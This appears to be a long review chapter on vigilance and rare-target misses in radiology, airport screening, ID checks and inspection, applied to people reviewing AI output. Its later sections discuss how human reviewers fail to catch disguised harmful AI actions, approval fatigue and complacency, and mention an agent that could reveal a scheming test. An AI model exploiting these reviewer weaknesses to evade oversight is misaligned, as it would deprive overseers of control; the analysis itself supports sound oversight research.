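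In practice, false alarms are often too rare to show whether a fall in hits reflects lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, and some of the sensitivity losses reported in the literature may be statistical artefacts. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4.5 for a whole session while the criterion becomes stricter, so that hits fall from 18 of 20 targets in the first half to 14 of 20 in the second. With 200 non-targets in each half, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.1 in the first half and 0.01 in the second, so the experimenter will probably see none in either. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The calculated d′ is then about 4.0 in the first half and 3.3 in the second, an apparent loss of sensitivity when only the criterion has changed.

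Lapses cause a similar problem. When someone has stopped paying attention, their answers don't depend on what is on the screen, and the standard formula doesn't account for that. A hit rate and a false alarm rate are only two measurements, so researchers can't use them alone to estimate all four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, how often lapses occur and how people guess during them.

In 2021, McCarley and Yamani proposed a way to tell why people detect fewer targets as a watch goes on. The experimenter varies how obvious the targets are and plots how often people say "yes" at each level, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. If people become stricter about saying "yes", the whole curve moves sideways. If they become less sensitive, it gets flatter. If their attention lapses, they miss even the most obvious targets some of the time, so the top of the curve drops.

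Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, used this method to compare the first and last four minutes of a session. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* also attributes a clear fall in detection to a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in how people guess. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, gives the same two leading causes in its title. These results are evidence against depletion as the main explanation, at least in fairly simple visual tasks. They fit better with a combination of wandering attention and falling expectations.

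Gyles and colleagues then tried a task that depends more on judgment than eyesight. They asked participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit network readings and pressed a key if the numbers together seemed to show malicious activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, so the two overlapped heavily. A fifth of the sets were malicious, and the session lasted 12 minutes. The rate of 40 sets a minute was fast enough to reduce sensitivity in earlier work.

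Among the 180 people in the analysis, hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four. Estimates from the model used in the analysis suggest that several larger changes partly offset one another. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. Their criterion hardly changed, but they got better at averaging the numbers.

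This is one of the more relevant laboratory results for people who review text or code, but it has weaknesses. The twelve-minute session was short, and the 20% prevalence was high. Gyles and colleagues also excluded 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any third of the session, including the last, which may have removed some of those who declined most. The model's estimate of guessing is also odd, because it implies that people pressed the key in 70% of early lapses, when someone whose mind has drifted would presumably press nothing. Some of these "lapses" may be hasty key presses.

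### Breast screening and baggage checks

Participants in a laboratory know that missing a signal has no real consequences. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial, at 46 breast screening centres in England, of whether the decline matters in real work. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order. If both become less alert towards the end of a batch, they are both more likely to miss cancers in the same women. The trial's software randomly assigned the second reader to read each batch in the same order as the first reader or in reverse. With opposite orders, a fresh reader should sometimes catch a cancer that a tired one missed.

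In the trial of 1,194,147 women, having the two readers view cases in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). Earlier records had suggested that reversing the order would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women. Readers also disagreed no more often when the orders were opposite. In most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the 16 centres that prevented this showed no benefit.

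A failed remedy is only indirect evidence that the problem doesn't exist, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also checked how each woman's position in the batch affected the first reader. The odds of detecting cancer were nearly the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048), while the share of women whom readers wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers became stricter, but the women they stopped recalling were almost all healthy. This can happen when people start with a very lenient criterion, because the first cases they drop show hardly any sign of disease.

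Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, so the batches may have been too short for a decline to show. But readers often worked through several batches in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's time stamps to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They also counted cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening. The readers had missed some of these, though others had probably grown since. As readers went on, neither the number of cancers they found per woman screened nor the share of all cancers they detected fell significantly.

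The result from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues doesn't rule out a small decline. The odds ratio for detection was 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, the central estimate is a fall of about 8% in the odds, and the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. Over 100 cases, the central estimate is a fall of about 4%. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, the number of cancers that radiologists detected fell by a similar amount, 5%, over the first 100 cases. The two sets of data are compatible with the same small decline, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast the Norwegian decline with their own result.

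Fatigue may not explain either decline. The Norwegian radiologists could have set difficult cases aside for later, and their recalls of healthy women fell by much more than their cancer detections did. In England, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% over 200 cases. Readers' sensitivity (d′) did not change in step with their criterion, which supports the explanation that they were becoming stricter about recalling women, not less able to see cancers.

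European rules limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the limit by having professional screeners inspect simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Performance didn't fall in either group, and the breaks didn't improve it. Buser and colleagues conclude that the limit is a precaution that lacks clear evidence.

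The same research group then ran a four-month study at an international airport, reported in Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). Some screeners kept to 20 minutes, while others could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Both groups detected about the same share of the simulated threats that the system inserted among real bags. But with 22 screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and people who can stop when they feel tired may do better than people who have to finish the hour. When bags arrived quickly, however, detection declined over time, which fits the laboratory results on event rate.

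Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier field studies of this kind among 608 vigilance studies in a medical database: the Norwegian study, the airport study and two of radar operators. One radar study, a brief wartime report, found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but doesn't give the number of operators. The other found no decline among 16 operators who watched live air traffic with simulated data mixed in.

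### When the work waits for the reviewer

A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think is probably the most important reason their readers didn't show the usual decline. The readers also chose their own breaks and had a strong motive to find cancers. The researchers expect similar results in other self-paced medical reading but caution against assuming them elsewhere. Most AI output also stays on the screen until the reviewer has decided, so someone who loses concentration halfway through a draft report can go back a page, which observers in Mackworth's clock test couldn't do. The clock test is a better guide to watching an AI agent act live, because an action can take effect before the reviewer can look again.

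People who control the pace can also spend less time looking. The English readers averaged 74 seconds on a case at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th. This faster reading and their stricter criterion resemble the two thresholds Wolfe and Van Wert used to explain the low-prevalence effect, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same model applies to time on task. Reading faster seems to have done little harm to the English readers' performance. In Norway, where readers spent less time on each case to begin with, faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detected cancers in a statistical model.

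Speeding up may reduce detection more in reviews of AI output than in mammography. An expert can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that something is wrong with a mammogram, and that first impression guides the rest of the search. A reviewer seems unlikely to find a wrong condition in a long program at a glance, and one who spends a quarter less time on the program probably leaves some of it unread.

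Like the mammogram readers, the paid testers in Anthropic's study worked at their own pace, yet their detection of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% as a session went on. The mammogram readers, however, were qualified specialists who examined at least 5,000 cases a year and whose centres audited their results. They had also known for years that cancer is rare, while the testers may still have been learning how rarely a prompt was dangerous.

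If the testers' main problem was that their criterion for flagging a command kept getting stricter, a break might have helped even if they weren't tired. The mammogram readers' recall rate fell from about 5% of women at the start of the day to about 3.5% by the 200th case, but was back to about 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more. The higher rate mostly meant more false alarms. The testers were approving most of the dangerous commands, so returning to their initial criterion would have helped them catch some more, but still only about 17%.

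## What screeners, radiologists and factory inspectors miss at work

Most participants in the experiments on rare targets were students or other volunteers, and nothing bad happened when they missed a tool or a letter T. Airport screeners, radiologists and factory inspectors have training, do the same kind of search every day and know that a miss can lead to deaths, all of which might protect them from the low-prevalence effect. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifted across their pooled experiments. A moderate difference could go undetected in a comparison like this, and professionals in an experiment usually know that no patient or passenger is at risk.

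Misses on the job are hard to study. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic and never return, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Targets are also too rare to collect quickly. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so observing 50 cancers would take roughly 14,000 ordinary cases. Researchers therefore either insert known targets into real work or bring professionals in for a test.

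### Baggage screening

Airport screeners clear or reject the X-ray image of each tray, often in about six seconds, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). The objects overlap, are partly transparent and, unlike the organs in a medical image, can lie anywhere. Screeners reject a tray when they recognise a prohibited item, but also when the contents are too cluttered to rule one out. A rejected tray usually has to be searched by hand while passengers wait. Screeners therefore see the delay and extra work a false alarm causes, but hardly ever see the consequences of a miss.

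Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US checkpoint screeners during their end-of-training evaluation, so the screeners had good reason to try hard. The screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* explains. "Rare" meant at most 5% of bags, and "common" meant 50%. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common.

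Prevalence changed in the fourth set, but the screeners also got feedback on their answers, which they had not had in the first three, and had practised on three sets by then. Feedback and practice could each have improved detection. Screeners also did better in the fifth set than in the first three, but either more practice or a lasting effect of the fourth set would produce that result. The experiment is good evidence that newly trained people miss more threats in conditions like those of the job, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from rarity. It can't show whether years at a checkpoint make the effect larger or smaller.

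Covert tests have produced much worse figures. In 2015, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to get dangerous items through airport checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, failed to stop 95% of them, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Press accounts at the time counted 67 failures in 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a paper on why some people find rare targets better than others, cites miss rates of 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists as real-world counterparts of the laboratory effect.

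The covert tests don't show that rarity caused the failures, because they had no comparison condition in which screeners who saw threats often were tested with the same items, hidden in the same way. Covert testers also try to find a checkpoint's weak points and hide items accordingly, so some items may have been unrecognisable on the screen however carefully anyone looked.

Checkpoint officers also miss things when they search people by hand. In one widely reported failure, a tester set off an alarm, and the officer who searched him missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Low expectations are a poor explanation for that miss, because the alarm had given the officer a reason to expect something. Live Science mentions another possible cause, which is that people who have found one target often overlook a second.

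The 95% figure is still useful as an estimate of how often a whole checkpoint fails against someone trying to beat it. In reviewing AI output, the closest parallel is a harmful action that an AI system has disguised. The miss rate for ordinary mistakes would probably underestimate how often reviewers miss disguised actions, and the covert tests suggest the gap could be large.

### Identity checks

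Security staff who compare faces with identity cards have an easier search than baggage screeners, because everything they need is in front of them. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) tested whether they accept more fake IDs when fakes are rare. In the first experiment, 78 people each saw 100 pairs of photographs online and judged whether both showed the same person. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. Twenty-four participants said they had checked IDs professionally for at least a year.

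When fake IDs were rare, both professionals and non-professionals accepted a larger share of them, which is consistent with a stricter criterion for calling an ID fake. When genuine IDs were rare, both groups wrongly rejected more of them. Two further experiments, which replaced one of the photographs with a video, also found no difference between professionals and non-professionals.

The evidence that professionals are no different is weaker than the evidence for the low-prevalence effect itself. Weatherford and colleagues divided participants among nine combinations of prevalence and feedback, three levels of each, so the 24 professionals in the first experiment averaged fewer than three per combination. The professionals also reported their own experience, and the researchers didn't ask for employers' names because they wanted honest answers.

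Experience can make checkers better at telling faces apart. Weatherford and colleagues describe earlier research with 204 people in which passport officers were better than novices at matching unfamiliar faces. But a skilled checker can still accept too many fakes because fakes are rare. Most differences between a person and their photograph come from age, hair or weight, so a checker learns to explain differences away. A programmer who reviews code from a reliable AI system may similarly assume that there was a good reason for an odd-looking line.

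Earlier experiments on matching faces to IDs found no sign that people decided too early, and extra time to reconsider didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool searches, by contrast, participants corrected most of their misses. An undo key is unlikely to help much when the reviewer has already seen the evidence and judged it harmless.

### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, one at a time to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, using fictitious names and records. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each case went to just one of them. None reported recognising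 a test case as out of place. The software identified a case as a test only when the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report.

Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. Half the cases in this session had cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. To rule out memory effects, Evans and colleagues excluded from the comparison any case the same radiologist had read in the clinic.

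| Setting | Prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The 30% miss rate in the clinic is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%.

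The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues couldn't raise prevalence to 50% in the clinic, because the radiologists would have noticed, and they couldn't ask them to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory. They argue that for some other difference to explain the extra misses, it would have to make radiologists worse at their real job than in a study, which seems unlikely if motivation is what matters. But the radiologists may also have had more time per case in the laboratory, where 100 cases in three hours allowed nearly two minutes each. The English readers in the fatigue study spent an average of 74 seconds or less. If the American radiologists also read faster in the clinic, a heavy workload could have caused part of the increase in misses.

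If the pooled readings are treated as those of a single reader, the miss and false alarm rates imply roughly a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.3 in the test session, compared with 1.4 and 0.2 in the clinic. The radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic, but they also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, a criterion strict enough to lower false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses only to about 17%. Shorter searches or interruptions could account for the rest of the increase in misses.

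This calculation depends on only ten false alarms in the clinic. If the true false-alarm rate there was 10% instead of 20%, a stricter criterion alone would explain the 30% miss rate. At that rate, ten false alarms in 50 healthy cases would be unusual but possible.

The radiologists' criterion also moved much less than the change in prevalence would justify. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.8 and fixed penalties for misses and false alarms, the criterion rises by about 2.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, but the radiologists' criterion rose by only about 0.4. They may have given misses more weight when the patients were real, or they may have brought habits from the clinic into the test session. If they brought those habits with them, the comparison understates how much rarity had affected them.

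Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. He argues that the 30% miss rate in the clinic falls within the 20–30% that other researchers estimate for screening in general, and that the rate more than halved when cancer was common. But 50 cancers is a small sample for such a conclusion. The radiologist who chose the cases wanted a range of difficulty, and some were old mammograms that another reader had passed as clear a year or two before somebody found the cancer. A different selection could have produced a different miss rate.

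The general estimate of how often radiologists miss cancer on mammograms is uncertain too. Researchers make it by looking back at earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with cancer and checking whether the disease was already visible. Evans and colleagues note that estimates range from 10% to 35%, partly because some reviewers know about the later diagnosis and others don't. A reviewer who knows where a tumour later appeared can see signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on.

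### Cervical smears

Cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope, showed a similar effect in a more controlled comparison. Evans, Wolfe and others asked cytologists in Boston and South Wales to judge photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in 2% or 5% of the photographs in one condition and 50% in the other. In Boston, the miss rate was 17% at high prevalence and 30% at low prevalence. The Welsh cytologists, who had the added task of marking where the abnormality was, also missed more at low prevalence.

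Both conditions in this experiment were tests, so a difference between clinic and laboratory can't explain the result. But a photograph is much easier to search than a whole smear, which can contain many thousands of cells, and the cytologists knew that no patient depended on their answer. The mammography study has different weaknesses and found an effect in the same direction, which makes it more likely that rarity itself is responsible for at least part of the increase.

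Cervical screening also shows how an organisation can underestimate its misses. Most American laboratories estimate theirs by having someone recheck slides that the first screener called normal, and many conclude that they find well over 95% of abnormal slides. In large blinded studies, the share was around 80%. The laboratories' estimates are too high because the recheck finds only about 30% of the borderline abnormalities that the first screener missed.

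Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal slides and the first screener finds 80. If a recheck finds six of the 20 missed slides, the laboratory knows of 86 abnormal slides and calculates a miss rate of 6 in 86, or 7%, when the true rate is 20%. If the recheck finds only two, the calculated rate falls to about 2%, so a worse recheck makes the first screener look better. A company that estimates its reviewers' miss rate by having colleagues recheck approved AI outputs would underestimate it in the same way.

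### Radiologists who didn't miss more

Two studies of radiologists seem to contradict these results. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images between 2% and 28% and found no effect on the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

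The AUC measures how well readers rank the images, regardless of where they set their criterion. The reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 in the earlier examples has an AUC of about 0.96 whether the criterion is 0 or 1, but misses nearly four times as many errors at 1. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. Gur's results conflict with the idea that rarity makes radiologists less able to recognise disease, but not with the idea that it makes them more reluctant to report it.

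*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) presents a more direct challenge, because the study measured misses. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 CT images of lungs, for up to one second per image. An image could contain bullae (air pockets, usually harmless when there is only one), ground-glass nodules (hazy spots that can be early cancer) or cancer itself.

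| Target | Share of images | Misses, radiologists | Misses, novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the rarest target least often. Nakashima and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants had to say which target they saw, not just whether there was one, and earlier experiments had found that this can reduce the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists also know that a bulla, unlike cancer, usually doesn't matter, and in everyday work they often don't mention one even when they see it.

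The second explanation fits the radiologists' results better than the first. If naming the target had removed the effect of rarity, the novices should have missed the three targets equally often. Instead, they missed rarer targets more often, although the differences were not statistically significant in this small group of ten. The radiologists seem to have applied a separate standard to each kind of lesion, as someone who cares about consequences should.

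The experiment doesn't show that rarity has no effect on radiologists in a clinic. Cancer was rare, but half the images contained something to report, so participants had no reason to get used to answering "nothing there". In breast screening or in the review of a reliable AI system, nearly all items contain nothing to report. The lesions, differently coloured discs larger than the blood vessels around them, were also easy to see, and the radiologists' d′ was about 4.5, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for the mammograms. When targets are that easy to see, even a large shift in criterion produces few misses. The 1.5% miss rate for cancer is about six misses in 400 chances.

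Knowing which targets are serious also protects people only against the kinds of target they know about. In another experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and one scan contained an image of a gorilla across five of its slices. Only four radiologists reported it. They had no reason to look for a gorilla, which is not a medical finding. A reviewer who looks for bugs in an AI agent's code may be in a similar position if the agent has done something nobody thought to check for, such as sending a file to the wrong place.

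Feedback may explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. Caruso and colleagues describe blood-cell experiments in which the low-prevalence effect depended on feedback for both experts and novices. Radiologists in a screening service, like reviewers of AI output, hear about many of their false alarms but few of their misses.

### Factory inspection

The low-prevalence effect appeared in factory inspection long before psychologists named it. In *Effect of defect rate on inspection accuracy* (1968), Douglas Harris reported that inspectors found a smaller share of defects when fewer items were defective.

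Judi See's *Visual Inspection* (2012), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, gives error rates of 20–30% as typical. Such figures come mostly from tests using items whose defects the researchers already know. See later ran a test like this in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex each examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They missed 15% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones.

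Those rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3. The inspectors missed fewer defects than is typical because they were willing to reject many good parts, not because the defects were obvious. A factory that couldn't afford to scrap or recheck a third of its good parts would have to accept more misses from the same people. The test also used only one mix of good and defective parts, so it doesn't show how the miss rate changes when defects are rarer.

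The most useful idea from this field is Colin Drury's model of inspection, which dates from the 1970s and divides the task into search and decision. An inspector must first look at the defect and then judge it bad enough to reject. The probability of detection is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{detect}) = P(\text{look at the defect}) \times P(\text{reject it, having looked}).$$

Wolfe and Van Wert's two thresholds follow the same division. Wolfe also summarises a similar scheme from radiology, based on eye tracking, that sorts misses into three kinds. The reader may never look at the target (a failure of search), look at it for less than about half a second, or examine it at length and still not report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three kinds about equally common. If a reader misses 30% of targets and a third of those misses are failures of search, the reader looks at 90%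 of targets and reports 78% of those.

Drury's approach also makes it possible to calculate how long a sensible inspector would search. Suppose the inspector's eyes move around an item at random and take τ seconds on average to land on a defect. The share of defects still unfound after t seconds is then e^(−t/τ). Let p be the share of items that are defective and W the value of catching a defect, measured in seconds of the inspector's time. If defects are rare and the inspector recognises every defect they look at, another second of search is worth its cost as long as

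$$\frac{pW}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau} > 1.$$

The inspector should stop when the two sides are equal, which leaves this share of the defects unfound:

$$e^{-t/\tau} = \frac{\tau}{pW}.$$

Halving the defect rate doubles the share of defects that the inspector never sees. The table uses τ = 10 seconds and W = 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours).

| Defective items | Best search time per item | Defects never looked at |
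|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 seconds | 1% |
| 1% | 23 seconds | 10% |
| 0.2% | 7 seconds | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0 seconds | 100% |

At 1 defect in 1,000 items, this inspector has no reason to look at all. The calculation for the ideal criterion led to a similar conclusion, but it concerned evidence the person had already seen. Here the inspector misses defects because they don't look for long enough, so telling them to be more suspicious of what they see wouldn't help.

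The same calculation applies to a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Suppose finding a serious fault takes a minute of reading on average (τ), and catching it saves 28 hours of work (W). If 1 change in 1,000 has such a fault, the programmer should spend about 31 seconds on each change, and will miss 60% of the faults by stopping before reaching them. Programmers don't read at random, and a good one starts with the parts most likely to be wrong, which lowers τ. Tools that point to risky lines could lower it further. If a fault harms the organisation more than the programmer, the organisation can raise W by making the programmer share the loss.

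### Miss rates by occupation

The miss rates in the table below can't be ranked, because the targets differ in difficulty and most of the figures come with a different false alarm rate or no reported one. The comparison within each study is more informative than the miss rate alone.

| Occupation | Prevalence | Miss rate | Comparison condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New airport screeners, simulated bags | 5% or less | Higher than in the comparison | 50% prevalence | Feedback and practice changed along with prevalence |
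| Airport checkpoints, 2015 covert tests | Very low, not measured | About 95% | None | Testers hid the items deliberately, and some failures had nothing to do with X-rays |
| ID checkers, photographs | 10% | Higher than in the comparison | 50% prevalence | Only 24 professionals, who reported their own experience |
| Radiologists, mammograms | About 1% | 30% | 12% at 50% prevalence | Real work compared with a test session |
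| Cytologists in Boston, photographs of cells | 2% or 5% | 30% | 17% at 50% prevalence | Photographs are easier to search than whole smears |
| Radiologists, lung cancer in CT images | 2%, but half of images had some target | 1.5% | 4.3% for harmless bullae at 40% prevalence | Targets were easy to see, and "nothing there" was right only half the time |
| Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts | One fixed test set | 15%, with 35% false alarms | None | Inspectors knew it was a test, and the defect rate didn't vary |

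## What happens when people check AI output

A programmer reviewing an AI agent's code has much the same problem as a baggage screener. Nearly every item is fine, but the rare exception could do serious harm. Some differences between the two tasks should make reviewers of AI output miss more errors, while others should help them catch more.

| Feature | Baggage search | Review of AI output | Expected effect on misses in AI review |
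|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | A known list of prohibited items | Anything wrong, including errors nobody has thought of | More |
| How targets look | Often hidden, but unlike most harmless objects | As fluent and tidy as correct output | More |
| Starting point | An image | A finished answer, often with reasons for it | More when the answer is wrong |
| Other work | None during a screening session | Often the reviewer's own project | More |
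| Pace | A few seconds per bag, with passengers waiting | The reviewer's own, unless an agent acts live | Fewer, if the reviewer uses the time |
| Ways to check | A search by hand | Running the code, looking up a source, asking questions | Fewer, if the reviewer uses them |
| Feedback | Fast for false alarms, rare for misses | Much the same, though some errors surface later | Little difference |

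A screener knows what a gun looks like, but someone reviewing a program or a report usually has no such picture of the error, which could be a missing step, a figure from the wrong year, or a command that is harmless in one folder but disastrous in another. AI errors may also differ from the human errors that reviewers have learned to expect. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test for whether another AI system is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the system that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

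Fluency makes wrong outputs harder to tell from correct ones, which in signal detection terms lowers the reviewer's sensitivity (d′). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers took similar shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

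A programmer can spend an hour on a change and run it to see what happens, while a screener often has six seconds. Gaube and colleagues argue that error detection depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Time and tools can make an error much easier to detect, but only if the reviewer uses them, and people have reasons not to use them after a long run of correct outputs.

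### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. AHRQ, a US health agency, warns that this tendency, called *automation complacency*, could affect clinicians who review AI output. It distinguishes complacency from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. AHRQ also calls the loss of alertness that results from complacency a vigilance decrement, but complacency and the vigilance decrement have different causes. Complacency requires a system that already seems to be doing the job, while Mackworth's observers got worse at detection over time with no automated system to rely on.

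In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers work on a flight simulation in half-hour sessions. The volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

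After about 20 minutes, people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks caught far fewer of its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. The average failure rate should have been about the same in both conditions, so the rarity of failures doesn't explain the difference. Steady performance seems to have led people to stop watching. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very well in both conditions. They could see the failures, but they gave the system less attention when they had other work to do.

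This suggests that people who only review AI output may catch more errors than people who review it while doing another task. Users of AI agents usually have another task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and that repeated permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

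In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described becoming complacent. One checked the AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another was caught out by a citation to an article that didn't exist, a jolt that they said made them start checking again. Several said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. Some of them did so knowingly, while others noticed only when something went wrong.

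### When checking stops paying

The people who deliberately checked less may have been making a reasonable choice, because checking takes time and usually finds nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Its model is close to the one for factory inspectors, with the cost of repairs added.

Suppose an AI draft has probability q of containing a serious error. The worker checks it for V minutes, and an error takes κ minutes to find on average, so the chance of missing it is e^(−V/κ), as in the inspection model. An error costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. The expected cost of checking, repairs and later damage is

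$$V + q\left[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})\,R + e^{-V/\kappa}\,c\right].$$

The checking time that minimises this cost is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

If the AI's error rate q is below the threshold q†, the best checking time is zero. Above the threshold, the worker misses a share q†/q of the errors, so the rate of errors released is q† however good the AI is. The table uses Lijo's example values, in which an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with later, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

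| AI error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Errors released per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0 minutes | 100% | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, just as many errors get through, and the whole benefit goes to the worker as saved time. If safety analysts measured the miss rate at a 10% error rate and assumed it would stay the same at 1%, they would predict about 8 released errors per 10,000 drafts instead of 85.

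The threshold falls as missed errors waste more time. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours, it would be worth spending about 12 minutes checking each draft even at an error rate of 0.1%, and reviewers would miss about 8% of errors. The model therefore does not justify skipping the check for the most serious errors, provided that the worker counts the organisation's losses as well as their own.

People also have to estimate the error rate themselves. In the model, if a worker believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, but still common enough to be worth some checking, ten times as many get through as with a correct estimate. In Lijo's example, this worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft but causes an overall loss of 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are causes a loss of only about 7 minutes.

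Lijo's exact results depend on the exponential formula for the chance of finding an error. With other detection curves, the rate of released errors changes with the AI's error rate, but too much trust still never improves the work. The model also leaves out the stricter criterion that people adopt when targets are rare, which could increase misses.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that another model had drafted, each with nine financial figures from three companies' official filings. Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

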